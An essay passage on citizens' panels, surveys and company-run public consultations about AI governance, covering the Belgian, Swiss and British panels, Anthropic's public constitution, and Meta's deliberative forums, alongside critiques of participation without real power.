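AI is technically difficult, and many people know little about how organisations use it. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 British adults for a study published in March 2025. According to Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*, 61% had heard of large language models such as ChatGPT, but only 18% knew that AI could help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Panels can teach people about such uses, but the outcome then depends heavily on who teaches them.

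Panels are also expensive for the number of people they involve. The organisers of a 60-person panel in Belgium sent out 16,200 letters, ran three weekends of meetings, paid each participant 320 euros, and provided childcare and hotel rooms. Even if the 60 had been a perfect random sample, the margin of error on any vote would have been about 13 percentage points.

The people who agree to take part are not typical. Organisers of a Swiss assembly wrote to 7,000 people and found 177 (2.5%) who were willing and able to attend for four days. These volunteers were more likely to have a degree than the other people who answered the organisers' survey, and less likely to be on the political right. Organisers can correct for education when they choose the final group, but not easily for an unusual interest in AI.

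Some critics think citizens' assemblies take power from elected politicians. Democracy Technologies, a news site, reports that such arguments contributed to the British Labour Party's decision to drop plans for assemblies. Maarten Demarsin, an organiser of the Belgian panel, replied that it was not meant to replace legislators. That answers the objection, but politicians can ignore a panel that only advises them.

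Organisers also choose the question, the speakers and the reading material, and any of these can shape the conclusions.

### Where expert authority should end

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argued that other scholars had shown why people outside science should have a say in technical decisions, but not how far that say should extend. They proposed separating the technical part of a decision from the political part. In their view, only people with relevant expertise should settle the technical part, though that expertise may come from experience instead of formal training. Experts should have no more say than other citizens in the political part. Collins and Evans regarded the Cumbrian farmers as experts on hill sheep, whose knowledge the government scientists should have used. By the same reasoning, a person who has spent months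 appealing against a computer's decision to stop their benefits might count as an expert on how the software fails in practice, but not on how to retrain it.

Brian Wynne, who had studied the Cumbrian farmers, and Sheila Jasanoff objected in 2003 that Collins and Evans took for granted the question to be decided. Someone has to define the issue before anyone can divide it into technical and political parts. At Asilomar, biologists defined the issue as one of laboratory accidents, which left out patents and weapons. The objection matters for the distraction claim because that dispute is largely over which AI problems belong on the agenda, and a panel that can only answer a question set by others cannot influence the agenda.

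Xiyue also divides the work, but by timing. Specialists should diagnose technical failures, because assemblies are slow and some of the information may be dangerous to share. Citizens could decide in advance what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether officials stayed within those limits. This is a good answer to the complaint that deliberation takes too long. The arrangement would work less well if the government kept most details of an incident secret, because someone would have to decide what the assembly could see.

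### What Britons want from AI governance

In the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey, 72% of respondents said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey. About 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm. Half did not feel that decisions about AI reflected their views and values.

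The survey asked about particular uses of AI, so it is more informative about present harms than about extinction. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute told Communications of the ACM that black and Asian people were much more concerned about some tools, such as facial recognition in policing. An average for the whole public would hide this difference. Modhvadia also rejects the deficit model, saying that people have nuanced views on what AI might mean for society that do not depend on technical understanding.

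People who feel unrepresented may not want to spend several weekends discussing policy. Most people invited to a panel do not volunteer, and many may just want regulators to do the work properly.

### Belgium's panel, from invitation to outcome

Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2024. Its foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, decided to hold a citizens' panel and chose AI as the subject. The Belgian presidency's *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* (2024) describes the process in detail.

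The organisers sent their letters to randomly selected addresses on 9 January, and 1,170 people volunteered, about 7% of those invited. From these, the organisers drew 60 by lot, balancing language, region, age, sex, social background and other characteristics. They included many people aged 16 to 24 (38% of the panel) because some of them would soon vote in European elections for the first time. Only three people dropped out.

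The panel had three set questions:

- What is its view on the further development of AI in Europe?
- What risks and opportunities does AI bring?
- What should European politicians and companies focus on over the next five years?

Participants chose the themes within those questions. On the first weekend, they tried out 15 uses of AI and questioned specialists. On the second, they worked in groups on themes such as health, work, democracy and defence. On the third, specialists commented on their drafts, and the panel then voted on each message.

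Participants approved nine messages almost unanimously. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and suggested a tax on robots to pay for training. They asked for labels on AI-generated images and for humans to keep the final say in medicine and war. They called monopolies a danger to democracy and devoted one message to AI's effects on the environment.

None of the nine messages was mainly about extinction or loss of control over AI. Participants did think about catastrophe, since their introduction opens with a panel member's poem that compares AI with TNT and the splitting of the atom. But they called for global AI agreements on ethics (including the use of AI in war), the climate and social justice.

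Petit and Oleart (2026), who observed the panel, argue in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that it created an appearance of public support for policies that suited large technology companies. The organisers asked how AI should develop, which left little room to discuss whether it should be developed at all. More than 40 experts took part, mostly from research, consulting and business, but none were critics from trade unions or digital rights groups. When a participant pointed out that the discussion of AI in war kept mentioning Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI against Palestinians, a moderator cut the comment short.

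Petit and Oleart also report that the organisers changed the speakers for the last weekend because they thought participants had become too critical of AI. This makes it hard to interpret the results of the panel's survey, in which participants scored statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree) before and after the panel.

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| I trust AI | 2.6 | 3.8 |
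| The development of AI worries me | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| AI is a threat to employment | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| AI has many useful applications | 4.9 | 5.0 |

The organisers took these figures to confirm that panels transform people's attitudes. But the new speakers may have contributed to the change, and there was no comparison group. The fall in worry about jobs is especially odd, since the same people listed unemployment, lower pay and difficulty retraining among the risks of AI. They may have thought governments could manage these problems.

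Petit and Oleart's criticism of the process is more convincing than their account of the results. They say the messages paid little attention to social and environmental effects, but the panel devoted whole messages to the environment, deepfakes and work. According to Press Club Brussels, there was "still some distance" between the citizens' concerns and the EU's AI Act, notably on deepfakes and the environment, so the panel did not merely endorse existing policy.

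The panel had little chance to change the AI Act, because negotiators had agreed on it in December 2023, before the first letters went out. The organisers hoped instead to inspire the EU's priorities for 2024–2029. They presented the messages to Belgian and European representatives on 25 May, a month before EU leaders adopted those priorities. Petit and Oleart doubt that the organisers ever meant the panel to achieve a particular policy. The EU did later ban nudification apps, but only after the outcry over Grok, and the ban had no obvious link to the panel.

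### Smaller panels in Britain and Switzerland

Connected by Data, which campaigns for the public to have a say over data, ran the People's Panel on AI during the Bletchley summit in 2023. The panel's 11 members, chosen by lot, attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events held alongside the summit. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI, a continuing role for citizens in British decisions about it, and support for workers whose jobs change. The official summit was mainly about extreme risks, but the panel's recommendations were mostly about who should have a say and how people would cope with AI at work.

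Four months later, the organisers' impression was that the panel was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions, though they did not link it to a particular government decision (Connected by Data, 2024). According to an article for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, a British charity, panel members became more hopeful as they learned the limits of the AI systems of the time, because AI began to seem less magical and more like a tool. Many of those limits have disappeared since 2023, so a new panel might not find the same lesson reassuring.

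The Swiss assembly is more informative because its organisers surveyed the public first and let participants choose the issues. It met over two weekends in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a survey of 734 people in French-speaking Switzerland and the conclusions of 40 volunteers from among them.

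| Possible problem | Share of the 734 who were very or extremely concerned |
|---|---|
| Malicious use, such as cyberattacks | 81% |
| Deepfakes and disinformation | 77% |
| Loss of privacy | 65% |
| AI becoming too powerful or uncontrollable | 63% |
| Job losses | 59% |
| Biased or unfair decisions | 50% |

Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss policy. The published figures imply that about 40% chose preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI, and about 17% chose preventing unemployment and supporting workers.

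The assembly's priorities were different. Its five main issues were the role of the state, access and education, work, telling human creations from AI ones, and responsible use. Loss of control was not among them, but participants said they did not want AI to make decisions in their place, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". Their 20 proposals included a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a task force against cybercrime.

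Discussion may have moved people towards problems they thought the Swiss government could solve. But the 40 participants were not typical of the 734, and the speakers may also have influenced them. The EPFL AI Center's account mentions sessions on how AI works, the resources it needs, data security, regulation and national independence in technology, but none on loss of control.

The organisers also had an interest in the outcome, since one proposal asks for lasting public funding for AI research and names EPFL as a possible recipient. Participants gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, so they evidently did not feel manipulated, but people notice a missing subject less easily than an unfair speaker.

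The assembly published its proposals in February 2026 as a basis for further discussion, and no authority had promised to adopt them. Support for such bodies is still growing in some places. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, 99 people attended a one-day meeting on AI in Edinburgh in spring 2026, and the resulting report called for a citizens' assembly. The meeting was for people with a stake or expertise in AI, so it was not a citizens' panel.

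### Writing rules for a chatbot

AI companies control their products, so they can act on public input more directly than a panel can influence a law. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 American adults to help write a chatbot's "constitution", a list of principles used to train it. They recruited people to match the population by age, sex, income and region, but excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI because earlier tests without this filter had produced poor data.

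Participants voted on each other's statements about how the chatbot should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements. The team kept 275 of these after removing duplicates, nonsense and irrelevant statements. To start the discussion, the team had supplied 21 examples, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution.

To choose the principles, Huang and colleagues used software to sort participants into two groups by similarity of opinion. For each statement, they multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed by the estimated share of the other that agreed. If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agreed, the score would be 0.9 × 0.85, or about 0.77, which is above the cut-off of 0.723.

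The scoring gives each group some power to block a statement, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a paper on how AI alignment resembles legal interpretation, is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. The larger group had 708 members and the smaller one 386. If everyone in the larger group and half the smaller group supported a statement, it would have about 82% support overall but score only 0.5, so the team would reject it. The scoring does not protect people who are a minority within both groups, such as people with a rare disability.

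About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to disabled people. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well in tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories tested, including disability, age and race. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this project. This is one of the clearest examples of public input changing an AI product, though Anthropic decided which idea to adopt.

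The team asked participants only how a chatbot should behave. Participants could tell it not to harm people, and one principle they chose resembles Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot must not injure a human being. They had no say in whether Anthropic should build more powerful models or how much it should spend on preventing loss of control. The team removed the proposal that AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution would not enable a model to do so.

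Like Anthropic, OpenAI has let the public influence how its product behaves but not what the company builds. In May 2023 it announced "democratic inputs" grants, which gave $100,000 to each of ten teams to test ways of letting the public decide what rules AI systems should follow, within the law. One team had Americans develop policies for how a chatbot should handle medical advice, vaccines and wars. OpenAI then set up a team to work on public input, and in August 2025 it published a survey of more than 1,000 people from around the world. Respondents mostly agreed with OpenAI's rules for its models, and the company changed some of the rules where they disagreed.

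### Deliberative polls with Meta and other companies

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run several large polls with Meta. The first on generative AI took place in October 2023 with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, according to Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI*. Participants discussed what principles should guide how chatbots deal with users. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) compares them with a control group of 1,108 people who did not deliberate, so the results are better evidence of the effect of discussion than the Belgian scores.

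Participants in Meta's forums have generally accepted a wide range of uses for chatbots as long as users are properly informed, according to Tech Policy Press. Meta says the 2023 results helped shape some of its most basic decisions about its AI products. Without a list of those decisions, outsiders cannot tell which ones Meta would have made anyway.

In November 2025 the lab held a forum on AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks for a user, with 503 people in India and the United States. Meta, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, the main questions were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In on the Future* gives the purpose as learning what an informed public would like AI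 to do for it. These questions are useful to companies that sell agents, but they give people little reason to discuss whether agents should exist or who is liable when an agent causes damage.

A month earlier, the same lab had held a deliberative poll on a present harm. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes how 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed a Colorado law on software that makes decisions about people. Generative AI was outside its scope. Because the subject was a law instead of a product, participants discussed regulation. The two forums show how much the choice of question matters, even when the same university uses the same method.

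### What people put first, and whether deliberation moved them

The table covers the trials with the clearest evidence about participants' priorities.

| Trial | Subject set beforehand | What participants emphasised | Change in attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Panel, 2023 | Events at the AI Fringe | A role for citizens, global governance and work | More hopeful, according to supporters |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | How a chatbot should behave | Objectivity, honesty and accessibility | Not reported |
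| Meta's forum, 2023 | How chatbots should deal with users | Informing users | More positive about AI |
| Belgium, 2024 | How AI should develop in Europe | Work, education, deepfakes, the environment and Europe's position | More trust and less worry |
| Switzerland, 2025 | AI in general | The state's role, education, work, copyright and cybercrime | More favourable to AI |

When people could choose their own themes, they put present harms and AI's everyday effects ahead of existential risk. This is some evidence that three years of warnings about extinction have not made people forget other problems. It does not show that an informed public would reject the warnings. To test that, a panel would have to hear from people such as Bengio and from their critics, consider the evidence on present harms, and then rank the risks.

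Deliberation tended to make people more positive about AI. In Meta's 2023 and 2024 forums, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives rose by 4 to 12 percentage points in seven countries. In the United States it rose from 50% to 54% in 2023. In the 2025 forum, fewer than half of the American participants thought AI's effect was positive even after deliberating, so deliberation does not seem to outweigh wider changes in opinion. Discussion also does not always make people more positive about a technology. Attitudes hardened during the GM Nation? debate, for example.

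The Belgian results also bear on the deference claim. Participants trusted AI more at the end, yet they asked for labels on AI images, stronger action on deepfakes and a proper response to their own work. Greater trust did not make them passive, but they had come to the panel specifically to make demands, so the results don't show whether people who become more trusting at home also keep asking for action.

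### Participation without power

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on housing policy for the US government, described participation as a ladder with eight rungs. On the bottom two, officials manipulate people or try to cure them of their complaints. On the next three, officials inform, consult or placate people but still make the decisions, which Arnstein called tokenism. Citizens have real power only on the top three, where they share decisions with officials, hold delegated authority or run a programme themselves.

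By this standard, the Belgian and Swiss panels were consultations. Collective Constitutional AI is harder to place, because participants' votes determined much of what went into one model's training, but Anthropic still made the decisions about its products. Arnstein's ladder also has a weakness as a guide to AI policy, because it treats more citizen control as better, and few people would want a panel to decide on its own whether a model is safe to release.

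Mona Sloane and colleagues applied a similar criticism to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They pointed out that people already take part in building AI, often without knowing it or being paid, for example when they label images to prove they are human. Companies may also consult people briefly and then present the product as fair, which Sloane and colleagues called "participation-washing". They wanted lasting relationships in which communities benefit and can influence the design.

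In *Power to the People?* (2022), Abeba Birhane and colleagues likewise warned that companies can use participation to make their projects look legitimate, but they also described projects that communities run themselves. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, asked people to record phrases in Māori so that it could build speech recognition for the language. About 2,500 people contributed more than 300 hours of speech in ten days, and Te Hiku kept control of the data instead of handing it to a large technology company. Such projects give people power over one system that matters to them, but not over national policy or the most advanced models.

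The philosopher Cristina Lafont, whom Petit and Oleart cite, has a deeper objection to citizens' panels. If politicians automatically adopted a panel's recommendations, everyone else would have to defer blindly to its few members. The public could then end up deferring to strangers instead of experts. Giving a panel the power to decide would address Arnstein's objection but strengthen Lafont's, so no panel can fully satisfy both.

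Defenders of advisory panels reply that the panels can inform legislators and the wider debate without binding anyone. But panels can inform the wider debate only if the public hears about them. The Belgian participants complained that their country's media had shown little interest, so most Belgians had no chance to be persuaded or to disagree.

Belgium's small German-speaking community has a stronger arrangement. Since 2019, a permanent council of citizens chosen by lot has selected the subjects for its citizens' assemblies. Politicians still make the decisions, which partly answers Lafont's objection, but the regional parliament must discuss the assemblies' recommendations and give reasons for rejecting any. If a country used this model for AI, citizens could decide for themselves whether to discuss deepfakes, hiring software or loss of control over AI.
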